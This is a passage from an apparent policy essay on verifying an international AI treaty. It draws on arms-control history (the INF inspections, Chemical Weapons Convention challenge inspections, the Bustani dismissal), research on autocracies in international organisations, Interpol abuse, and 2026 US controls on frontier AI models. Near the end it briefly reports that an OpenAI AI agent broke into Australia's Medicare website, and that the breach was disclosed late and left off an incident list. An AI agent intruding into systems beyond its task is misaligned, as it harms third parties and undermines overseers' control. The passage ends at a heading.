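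The inspections put few demands on ordinary people, because inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, which hardly any private individuals have. But the NPT sets no conditions on how a government treats its citizens. Iraq was a member throughout Saddam Hussein's rule, and North Korea was a member until it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### Inspectors at the missile factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the strongest historical support for the idea that rivals will check each other. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, banning land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not show what was inside a missile factory or a closed canister, and neither government would take the other's word, so the treaty gave both sides the same inspection rights.

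For the first three years, each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year. The limit was 15 for the next five years and ten for the last five, or 185 in all. Counting every type of inspection, including visits to watch missiles being destroyed, the State Department (2001) gives these totals:

| | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections over 13 years | 851 | 540 |
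| Sites the other side declared | 133 | 31 |
| Average inspections per site | 6 | 17 |

The Americans made more inspections because the Soviet Union had more sites and more missiles to destroy. The two sides recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items in the opening inspections, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two thirds of them Soviet.

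Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans lived at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. Workers at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage much like one in the banned SS-20. An American official quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) called the regime one of "unparalleled intrusiveness".

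Distrust made each government want to see the other's secrets, but it also gave each a reason to protect its own. The United States had wanted inspections at any suspected site, but dropped the demand in 1987 as officials faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors getting the same access to American factories and intelligence facilities.

Each government judged the other's compliance itself, without a neutral agency. An American inspector quoted in the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s* recorded his findings and sent them to Washington, where other officials decided whether the Soviet Union had complied. The two governments settled technical problems in a joint commission. This arrangement created no powerful international body, but it gave other countries no vote. They included the seven European states that had the missiles on their territory, although those states did benefit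 when the missiles were removed.

The inspections expired in May 2001, although the ban was permanent. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the ban with a new cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. Inspectors no longer had the right to visit any sites, and visits might not have settled the dispute anyway, because the treaty had allowed them only at declared sites. The United States also objected that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, and it withdrew in August 2019.

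If the right to inspect data centres expires before the limits on AI do, neither side will have much reason to keep trusting the other to comply. An AI treaty with short expiry dates for surveillance powers would therefore need to keep these inspections for as long as the limits last.

The INF inspections did not require anyone to monitor ordinary Americans or Russians. Nor did they keep the Soviet government in power, since it collapsed three years after the inspectors arrived. But the treaty gave Soviet citizens no new rights, and their government could already monitor them through the KGB. Gorbachev was loosening controls at home when he agreed to the inspections, so the case is weak evidence of what a government tightening them would accept or do.

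### A right to inspect that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats its members much more equally than the NPT does. It bans chemical weapons for all of them, and any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. Under Article IX, the accused government may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in that decision.

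China could veto an inspection under the MIRI agreement but not under this rule. Brazil could also demand an inspection in the United States, and every member would receive the report. The inspection team may not include anyone from the accusing or accused country.

Individuals and companies get some protection too. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* exempts people leaving the site from inspection and prohibits inspectors from keeping irrelevant material. A government can cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. The convention also takes account of constitutional limits on searches. The MIRI agreement borrows the idea of a challenge inspection but would let foreign officials search people as they leave.

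Title 22 of the U.S. Code adds further safeguards. The owner of a site can refuse entry for any reason, and the government must then get a warrant. For a challenge inspection, it must show probable cause. Inspectors generally may not examine personnel, financial or research data. An AI treaty could require every member to pass a similar law, but a warrant protects people only where judges can refuse to issue one.

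The same American law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention requires members to permit inspections and has no such exception, so a president who used this power could put the United States in breach of the convention without breaking American law. A superpower might sign an equally strict AI treaty and then write a similar exception into its own law.

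Nobody knows how the challenge procedure would work in a serious dispute. No member had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The OPCW still trains for one, but 107 of its 193 members had not told it which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Governments have preferred to invite the OPCW in or arrange special missions, as in Syria. The threat of an inspection may deter cheating, and governments may also hesitate to request one for fear of revealing their intelligence or provoking a request against themselves.

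Unlike the INF Treaty, the convention prohibits governments from using the banned weapons on their own people. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent in Siberia. After he reached Germany, the OPCW confirmed the type of poison at the German government's request. Russia denied involvement, and Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. The convention did not save these victims, but it gave other governments legal grounds to investigate and protest. An AI treaty might help citizens at least that much if it listed specific abuses by their own governments as violations.

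### The removal of José Bustani

The United States was able to force out the head of the OPCW even though all members had equal formal rights. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the organisation's first director-general in 1997. Members unanimously renewed his appointment in 2000, a year early, but by January 2002 the United States wanted him removed.

American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging the organisation's money and overstepping his role. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that they also objected when he tried to remove his Australian deputy, and claimed he had threatened punitive inspections in five countries that complained about his work. Bustani replied that the organisation was short of money because its members had set its budget too low. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session*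 (2002), he said that one member had tried to make him hand over every inspection report, and that his offer of an independent inquiry had been refused.

Iraq may have been another motive. Bustani was trying to bring it into the convention, which would have allowed his inspectors to go there. According to an Associated Press investigation in the Sun Journal, they would have found no chemical weapons, undercutting the American case for war. John Bolton, the US official responsible for arms control, said Iraq was irrelevant to Bustani's job. But the United States had complained about Bustani's plans for Iraq in its paper against him, so Bolton's denial is hard to accept in full.

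The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its contribution. Bustani put the unpaid amount at just six million euros. In a written answer in Hansard (2002), the British government said it supported Bustani's removal to keep the convention viable.

The voting rules also mattered. The United States first asked the Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in Bustani. The Council could ask him to resign but could not dismiss him. After losing that vote, the United States called a special session of all members.

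| | For | Against | Abstained | Threshold | Result | Under the other body's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, March 2002 | 17 | 5 | 18 | Two thirds of all members | Failed | Passed, with 77% of votes cast |
| All members, April 2002 | 48 | 7 | 43 | Two thirds of votes cast | Passed | Failed, with a third of all members |

An abstention had the same effect as a vote against the motion in March, but in April it made the motion easier to pass, so governments that did not want to offend Washington could help it without voting for it. Only 48 of the 145 members voted to dismiss Bustani. A treaty body that wanted an independent chief inspector could prevent this by requiring two thirds of all members to approve a dismissal.

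Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears complaints from international civil servants. *Judgment No. 2232* found his dismissal unlawful. The judges said members could remove the head of an international organisation early only in exceptional cases, such as grave misconduct, and only after a fair hearing before an independent body. The American ambassador had told members that the director-general "serves at their pleasure" (Mahley, 2002, *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*).

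The ruling came in July 2003, almost 15 months after the vote and four months after the invasion of Iraq. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary and 50,000 euros for moral injury. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW already had a new director-general. A court able to suspend the dismissal within days would have been a much stronger check.

Bustani may not have acted entirely on principle. The American delegation quoted a private document in which he had apparently offered to replace his deputy with an American of Washington's choice if the special session could be avoided (OPCW, 2002). If the document is accurate, it is further evidence of the pressure that a large funder can exert. An AI inspectorate that relied on American and Chinese money would be more vulnerable, because its director would have two governments to please. Members could reduce the risk by paying several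 years' contributions in advance and limiting any one country's share.

### Are AI chips like nuclear material?

Chips should be easier to control than nuclear materials in two respects. Many countries have uranium deposits, and Baruch's Authority would have had to survey the whole world for them. Chip inspectors could start with the few companies that make advanced chips and their key components. Chips also become outdated within years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for far longer, so a treaty that tracked new chips would soon cover most of the world's computing power.

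The concentration of chip production is a good argument for limiting surveillance of the public, because the more chips inspectors can track from the factory, the less reason anyone has to search offices and homes. But it also makes it easier for the few governments that control the supply to form a privileged club, which could keep chips from everyone else. Excluded countries could not mine their own supply, as some can with uranium.

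The quantities are also much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 20 million frontier chips is about 2,600 times the number of items that INF inspectors recorded in 1988. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching workers cut it up, but they could never be as sure that a company had deleted every copy of a trained model. Chips, unlike stored missiles, can also become more dangerous over time, because better algorithms let people do more with them.

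*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to another difference. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. AI researchers have no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens, and their methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are not yet conclusive. This is less of a problem for a treaty that counts chips or limits training runs than for one like Plan A, which would cap AI ability, because two governments can agree on the number of chips and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

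Facilities with civilian uses can still be inspected. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nuclear inspectors also have to deal with companies, confidential information and material that has peaceful uses. Chemical inspectors can check commercial plants without tracking every customer who buys paint or fertiliser, because samples and production records reveal a good deal about what a plant makes. In a data centre, the equivalent evidence may be in the customers' own data, so a careless inspection method could expose the data of people who have nothing to do with the treaty.

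Speed also matters more in AI inspections than in chemical ones. A government facing a chemical challenge inspection can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site. Counting the minimum 12 hours' notice, that is five days. Chemical residues may still be there, but a company could erase its computer logs and send a model abroad in much less time. AI inspectors would therefore probably need continuous monitoring, which would reveal more about legitimate users than occasional visits would.

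The leading AI companies are also in a stronger position than the missile makers were. A missile plant worked for its government, which could order it to let inspectors in. The AI companies sell to businesses and individuals worldwide, and governments increasingly depend on them. They could help write the inspection rules, and they know much more about their own systems than most officials do. None of the four cases shows whether a treaty could stop companies like these from using its rules to keep out competitors.

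The cases also don't show what governments would do with inspection tools that were useful against their own citizens. The Soviet government had little opportunity to misuse a list of SS-20 launchers, which was no help in finding dissidents, but records of who asked an AI about organising a strike would be very useful to the police. Arms control makes it reasonable to expect that the US and China could count each other's chips without watching everyone, but only if the treaty keeps such records from both inspectors and governments.

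## What statistical studies find about international organisations and autocratic rule

Political scientists have studied more than a hundred countries to see whether international bodies usually help rulers stay in power, which a handful of arms-control treaties can't show. They find that the effect depends largely on who the other members are. Organisations made up mostly of democracies seem to help countries become democratic, and those made up mostly of autocracies seem to help autocrats survive. Both findings are weakened by the fact that governments choose which organisations to join.

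### Democratic clubs and autocratic ones

Early research was hopeful. Pevehouse (2002), in *Democracy from the Outside-In?*, found that membership of regional organisations was associated with transitions to democracy between 1950 and 1992. In a later book, Pevehouse traced how this worked in six countries, including Greece, Hungary and Peru. Generals and business owners can often stop a transition, and an organisation can change their incentives, for example by offering trade that the country would lose after a coup.

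Autocrats can also help one another, and *Illiberal Regimes and International Organizations* (Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues, 2024) describes a marked turn towards studying this over the past decade. The political scientist Maria Debre followed 119 autocratic regimes and 72 regional organisations between 1945 and 2020, according to a review in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* (2025). Regimes whose fellow members were more autocratic were less likely to give way to democracy, but just as likely as others to lose power to a different autocracy.

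Debre (2025) recounts in *Five Questions on How Dictators’ Clubs are Defending Autocracy* how the Southern African Development Community (SADC) blocked the publication of independent reports on Zimbabwe’s 2008 election, then helped broker a deal that kept Robert Mugabe in office. SADC did not intervene in 2017, however, when the army removed Mugabe but the ruling party stayed in power.

Debre says that belonging to a highly autocratic organisation, such as the Gulf Cooperation Council of Arab monarchies, makes a regime more than six times as likely to survive. The figure must describe much longer periods than a year or some other measure of risk, because a probability can rise more than sixfold only if it starts below one in six, and most regimes are far more likely than that to survive any given year.

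*Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2022) looked for gradual change in authoritarian rule rather than its collapse. It studied 205 authoritarian governments in 103 countries from 1951 to 2010. For each country in each year, it averaged the democracy scores, from 0 to 10, of the other members of all its regional organisations. In 2000, Liberia belonged to three such organisations, whose other members averaged about 3.6.

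When a country's fellow members were 1.87 points more autocratic (one standard deviation), its own democracy score fell by an extra 0.07 points over one year, 0.18 over three years and 0.31 over five. These effects are small. Even the five-year effect is only about 6% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to 5, where Cottiero and Haggard draw the line between autocracy and electoral democracy. The pattern also did not hold when they gave richer members more weight.

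They then examined what the 29 most autocratic organisations do. Twenty-four had agreements on police cooperation, 20 had sent election observers and 12 had intervened militarily in a member state. In 2011 the Gulf Cooperation Council sent troops to Bahrain during mass protests and promised at least $10 billion each to Bahrain and Oman. But the study compares these organisations with a wider set of authoritarian ones, not with democratic ones, which also observe elections and share police information. Bahrain's king may also not have needed an organisation. Studies in Intelligence raises the possibility that help from a single country would have served such regimes just as well. Debre, however, argues that Saudi Arabia hesitates to send troops without the other Gulf monarchies' support.

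### Do the clubs protect rulers, or do secure rulers join them?

Suppose there are 100 autocracies, half of them secure and half shaky. Over ten years, 10% of the secure regimes and 40% of the shaky ones fall. Suppose also that a club of autocrats does nothing for its members, but secure regimes are more likely to join it.

| | Secure regimes | Shaky regimes | Total that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40, of which 4 fall | 10, of which 4 fall | 8 of 50 (16%) |
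| Non-members | 10, of which 1 falls | 40, of which 16 fall | 17 of 50 (34%) |

If secure autocratic regimes are more likely to join an international organisation than shaky ones, membership can appear to halve a regime's risk of falling even when it has no effect. Comparing equally secure regimes would then show that members and non-members fall equally often. Economic growth and oil wealth are easy enough to measure, but outsiders can't see how loyal a ruler's secret police are, so researchers can't fully make that comparison.

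The same problem affects the hopeful findings. Mansfield and Pevehouse, in *Democratization and International Organizations*, argue that democratising countries are especially likely to join organisations because their leaders struggle to convince people that the reforms will last. They found that a move from autocracy to democracy raised the expected number of memberships by 20%. An organisation may therefore get credit for a change that was already under way, though it may deserve some if joining makes the reforms harder to undo.

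*Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines memberships from 1816 to 2023. Democracies belonged to more organisations over the whole period, but the link appeared mainly in the 1940s and 1950s and again from the 1970s to the 1990s. It has generally been absent since 2000. Much of Pevehouse's original evidence comes from decades when becoming democratic and joining organisations went together, so it is an unreliable guide to a treaty that countries might sign in the late 2020s.

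Researchers deal with selection in several ways, none of them complete. Debre controls for other likely causes of survival, but Studies in Intelligence concludes only that autocratic clubs "create or reveal" something that protects their members. If they merely reveal it, the rulers would have survived anyway. Pevehouse adds case studies, which can show that an organisation pressured generals but not what the generals would have done without that pressure.

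Cottiero and Haggard compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between countries. They also estimate how inclined each regime was to join more authoritarian organisations and adjust for that. The adjustment made almost no difference, which could mean that the inclination hardly matters or that their estimate failed to capture it.

The study also tested for effects that should not exist. Autocratic fellow members had no apparent effect on democracies, and belonging to its least autocratic organisation did not seem to make a country more autocratic. This is reassuring, but the method could still give misleading results if a ruler decided to crack down and join an organisation at the same time.

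### Why a torturer might sign a ban on torture

*Mobilizing for Human Rights*, by Simmons, combines statistics with case studies and finds that ratifying human rights treaties improves governments' conduct on average, most of all in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Simmons thinks the treaties work by giving people inside a country new allies and a public standard to hold their government to. This requires people who can organise and complain without being forcibly disappeared, so the finding gives little reason to expect such treaties to help dissidents in China.

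Many governments that practise torture still sign the Convention Against Torture. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, cite an estimate that 83% of signatories violate some part of the convention in an average year, and 42% do so systematically. Autocrats who signed were also more likely than those who didn't to have tortured heavily beforehand.

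Hollyer and Rosendorff's explanation is that signing the convention can frighten the opposition. Members must prosecute or extradite torturers they find on their territory, so a ruler who signs and keeps torturing will be in more danger after losing power. Only someone determined to stay in power would accept that risk. The opposition understands this and makes less effort to remove the ruler. Torture may then decline because there is less resistance to suppress, which would look like progress in human rights scores.

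To test this, they examined 129 authoritarian leaders between 1985 and 1996, of whom 74 never came under the convention. They estimated the risk that a leader who had lasted until a given day would then lose office. The coefficient on signing was −0.66, which means that signatories faced about half the risk of similar leaders who hadn't signed (e^−0.66 ≈ 0.52). When they excluded leaders who had inherited a predecessor's signature, signatories' risk was about 37% of non-signatories'.

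Hollyer and Rosendorff say that these results do not show that signing keeps rulers in power, because their own theory predicts that the most determined rulers are the ones who sign. When they looked at ratification, the step that makes a treaty binding, the result was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. Their data also end before the best-known arrest of a former ruler over torture, that of Chile's Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998, so it is hard to know how seriously earlier rulers took the threat of arrest. The political scientist James Vreeland has a simpler explanation, that opposition parties both provoke torture and push governments to sign.

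Even so, a government's signature on an AI treaty would be weak evidence that it meant to respect the treaty's protections for citizens. Severe personal penalties could also backfire by giving a leader who had already approved a secret project another reason to refuse to leave office. Scher and colleagues, for example, suggest that some deliberate attempts to build superintelligence could count as crimes against humanity.

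### How autocrats use Interpol

Some governments use Interpol, the international police organisation, against exiles, although its constitution forbids political work and it is not generally seen as a club for dictators. They do this through red notices, which any of the 196 member countries can request. A red notice asks police around the world to find a person and hold them for extradition.

*Weaponizing Interpol* (Lemon 2019) reports that the number of new red notices rose from 1,277 in 2002 to 13,048 in 2017, partly because a new online system made them much easier to send. About 86,000 are now in circulation, fewer than a tenth of them public. Leaked files described in Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* show that 21 of the 30 countries with the most notices were not democracies. Russia had by far the most. These totals are a poor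 measure of abuse, since a country may simply have many fugitives.

An Interpol notice can do harm even if no country extradites the person. Lemon interviewed 23 people from Russia, Turkey, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan who had been targets. Being listed can make it hard to travel, open a bank account, rent a home or find work. Tatlow (2026) interviewed Idris Hasan, a Uyghur exile, for *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*. Morocco arrested him in July 2021 on a Chinese notice. Interpol withdrew the notice the next month, but Morocco kept him in jail for 43 months.

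Interpol says it reviews every notice carefully, and it has caught many real criminals, including war criminals from Bosnia. People can complain to a commission, which removed the files of at least 322 complainants in 2024. According to Disclose, nearly half of the 194 files linked to Russia the commission reviewed that year broke Interpol's rules. The share of all Russian notices that are abusive may be lower, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. But many targets don't know they are listed, and some can't afford a lawyer.

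Tighter checks have led some governments to switch to other forms of abuse. While Interpol was watching Belarus's requests closely, Belarus reported the opposition figure Veronika Tsepkalo's car as stolen. Police arrested her at the Albanian-Greek border in August 2024. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* reports that some governments trace people through Interpol's messaging system, so the people targeted have no notice to challenge. Interpol has meanwhile eased its special checks on Russia.

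The New Lines Institute (2025) blames the continuing abuse on Interpol's rules and the lack of freedom in most of its member states. Donations may also make reform less likely. In 2017 the United Arab Emirates, which critics accuse of using Interpol notices to collect debts, gave the organisation $54 million, about as much as all other members' required contributions combined.

In 2026 Interpol's members voted unanimously to launch another tool, the Silver Notice, which Interpol (2026) presents as a way to find criminals' assets. Lawyers told Tatlow that it might be more worrying than the red notice. Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026) warn in *The Need to Reject Interpol's Privileges and Immunities Agreement* that a proposed agreement on Interpol's legal protections would make it easier for autocracies to persecute exiles.

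An AI inspectorate could count chips without circulating anybody's name. A treaty that restricted research would be more dangerous, because a government could accuse an exiled programmer of illegally training an AI model and ask another member to search the programmer's flat. The inspectorate would need to examine the evidence before passing on such a request. Hasan's case also suggests requiring members to release anyone they are holding solely on a request that the inspectorate has withdrawn.

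### One democracy and one autocracy

The statistical studies cover regional organisations, most of them with many members, so they provide little direct evidence about a council made up of only the United States and China. On Cottiero and Haggard's measure, such a council would count as very autocratic for the United States, whose only partner would be China, and very democratic for China. Cottiero and Haggard found no effect of autocratic partners on democracies, which is mildly encouraging for Americans.

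A pact is unlikely to make China much more democratic. Suppose an autocracy belongs to ten organisations whose other members average 3 on the democracy scale, then signs a pact with a country that scores 8. The average across its organisations rises to about 3.45. If Cottiero and Haggard's estimate were entirely causal, the autocracy's own score would be about 0.07 points higher after five years than without the pact.

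They also found that countries that shared more organisations with China became slightly more democratic, other things being equal, while those that shared more with Russia became less so. This counts against the idea that any organisation that includes China helps autocrats stay in power. But the researchers included these figures only to rule out other explanations, so the figures are not evidence that China spreads democracy. The data also stop in 2010, before Xi Jinping took power.

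Debre's mixed organisations are a closer comparison. SADC protected Mugabe even though its members include democracies such as South Africa and Botswana. Debre attributes this to old loyalties among former liberation movements, decisions by consensus and a strong norm against interfering in other members' politics. The American and Chinese governments have no such loyalties, and American leaders don't fear that protests in China will spread to the United States. But the MIRI agreement would also require consensus, and an American president might worry that a new Chinese government would expel the inspectors. The president could then think it prudent to keep quiet about repression in China, even if the two governments had never agreed to ignore each other's abuses.

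A wider treaty could more closely resemble a club of autocracies. Plan A would offer other countries data centres and a share of the wealth from AI in return for accepting its rules. In an autocracy, that money could pay for patronage or police, much as aid from the Gulf monarchies helped Bahrain's king. To avoid this, negotiators could have the money paid directly to citizens, where the government allowed it.

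Whether an international organisation protects autocratic rule seems to depend more on its members' regimes than on its treaty's formal design. In Debre's research, the share of autocracies among the members was the most important condition for protecting a regime, and organisations could do this without a dominant power. The Southern African Development Community had a human rights court, but its members dismantled it after it ruled against Mugabe.

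An organisation's design still affects how much its members can abuse it. Belarus probably resorted to a stolen-car report because red notices had become harder to misuse. Collecting less information is an even better protection. Interpol handles people's names and whereabouts, so a hostile member can always find some way to misuse it.

Debre finds that regional organisations tend to reinforce whatever direction a country is already moving in, but can't necessarily change it. Meyerrose, in *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In*, argues that handing policy to international organisations, even liberal ones, can itself weaken democracy. If a US–China council set the limits on AI, some decisions would move from Congress to the president, who would control the American vote. That extra power could be very useful to a president who was already weakening the courts.

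## How governments and companies have used control over AI in 2025 and 2026

No treaty yet limits the most capable AI, but American officials and companies already decide who may buy advanced chips, which models the public may use and who may inspect the developers. The same people would probably enforce much of a treaty, so their conduct is partial evidence of how they would do so. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where journalists and courts can make some of it public. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, notes that China's government already has a veto over which AI products people may use and what those products may say.

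| Control in 2026 | Who decides | Legal basis | What the public can see | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January chip rules | Commerce Department | Export-control law | The general conditions | Exporters, within the department |
| June order on access to models before release | White House and National Security Agency | An order that invokes no statute | The order, but not the detailed framework | No known procedure |
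| June withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Commerce Department | Export-control law | The restriction and a general reason | Anthropic, with limited access to the courts |
| September safety commitment | The companies | None | The text | Nobody |
| Outside assessors | Anthropic and OpenAI | Private agreements | Reports, with some redactions | Nobody outside the agreements |

### Chips for approved customers

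In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began judging applications for licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The exporter must show that the sales will not cause a shortage for American buyers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers.

These rules have a firmer legal basis than that year's other controls on AI, because Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 and the department published its conditions. But the Act exempts export controls from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. An exporter that fails to get a licence can appeal to a senior official in the same department, while a customer whom a seller turns away has no equivalent right. If the US enforced an AI treaty through this law, the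 exemption would also apply to the treaty's chip licences unless Congress removed it.

Plan A cites the January rules as a sign that chip controls need not be oppressive. Those rules mostly affect a few exporters and their corporate customers, so they are weak evidence about controls on models that millions of people use. The government's first attempt at controlling such models caused much more disruption.

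### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

President Trump signed an order on 2 June that lets the government examine the most advanced models before their release. According to O'Brien, of the Associated Press, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order makes participation voluntary and disclaims any power to require licences.

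Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains how the order works. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, tests how good a model is at hacking and decides whether the order covers it. The developer of a covered model gives the government access for 30 days, then shares the model with "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners may keep the model to themselves, or require the developer to release it to everyone else afterwards.

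Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for deciding which models the framework covers is classified, and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A small company could therefore spend a year building a model without knowing whether the government would want to examine it.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) describes a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for all customers, so Americans lost access too. The department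 lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

Officials restricted Anthropic's Claude models because they were worried about cybersecurity, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects retaliation instead, because the administration had feuded with Anthropic for almost a year over how the military could use its AI. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also points to that feud, during which the Defense Department tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", but accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without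 the government's evidence, and keeping it secret also hurt officials if their reasons were good.

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without a directive. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". The Center for American Progress reports that the administration gave the company a "green light" for a general launch on 8 July, and argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. That description seems right for those weeks, though nobody has shown that the government would punish every company that refused.

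Two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that by July officials were also choosing who got early access. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies.

### Sixty pages that nobody may read

The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews around 1 August but did not publish it. The June order did not require it to, as Axios noted in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the group wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the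 legal authority for the reviews.

The government agreed in September to search for a narrower set of documents, but on 30 October it refused to release any of them. Its letter, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes, lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- The framework takes up seven pages, dated 31 July. The government's reasons for withholding it include national security.
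- A draft executive order from May takes up another seven. This is the record that the government identified as covering its legal authority, and it claims that the draft is privileged.
- The other 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release. Here the government's reasons include the confidentiality of companies' customer lists.

The earliest of those messages dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. The White House's statement to CNBC may still be literally true, since clearing a company for early access is different from approving a release, but a company waiting to use the model would see little difference.

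Semafor's milder explanation for the secrecy is that the government doesn't yet have much of a method to hide. A seven-page framework fits that view. But a thin framework can still give officials a lot of power, because they have to use their own discretion to decide whatever it leaves out.

The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has produced evidence of anything like this, but if it happened, the Democrats might never learn that they had something to appeal. Protect Democracy can still ask a judge to order the documents' release, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

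The secrecy also affects competition. The large companies that attended the White House meetings accepted the framework, while much of the industry does not know which models it covers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Just Security argues that leading companies gain from this arrangement because they can help write the rules and become trusted partners, while smaller ones struggle to catch up. The AEI, a conservative think tank that opposed vetting models, also warned that licensing could protect incumbents. Critics asked the government in a letter to share how it reviews models before wide release, according to The Next Web. Publishing the rules would help newcomers more than incumbents, because incumbents already know them.

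### The companies ask to slow down

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, and Beatrice Walton welcomed such warnings as a reason for urgent legal work between countries. They want governments to regulate AI, while Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly.

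On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

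Subscribers would lose if rivals agreed to improve their products more slowly. A slowdown could also entrench the leading companies if it were compulsory for everybody, whereas a voluntary slowdown by the leaders alone would help their competitors. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a rival and both improve at the same rate. If only the leader halves its speed, the rival catches up after a year. If both halve their speed, the rival needs 12 months instead of six to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can sell each advance for twice as long before the rival matches it.

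The companies' plans to write rules are better evidence of entrenchment than their call to slow down. James Görgen, a critic of the industry, describes these plans in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026). Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how developers report incidents.

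OpenAI's handling of one incident shows why outsiders might want a say in that. In June, one of its AI agents broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, the company learned of the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. OpenAI then left the breach off a list of incidents it published with its own reporting rules.

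The antitrust suit could make the companies explain their contacts in court, which would limit their ability to coordinate privately, but it might also discourage useful cooperation on safety. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A treaty would partly avoid the problem because companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with their competitors, though governments would have to make sure that the companies had not drafted the law.

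### A "morally binding" promise

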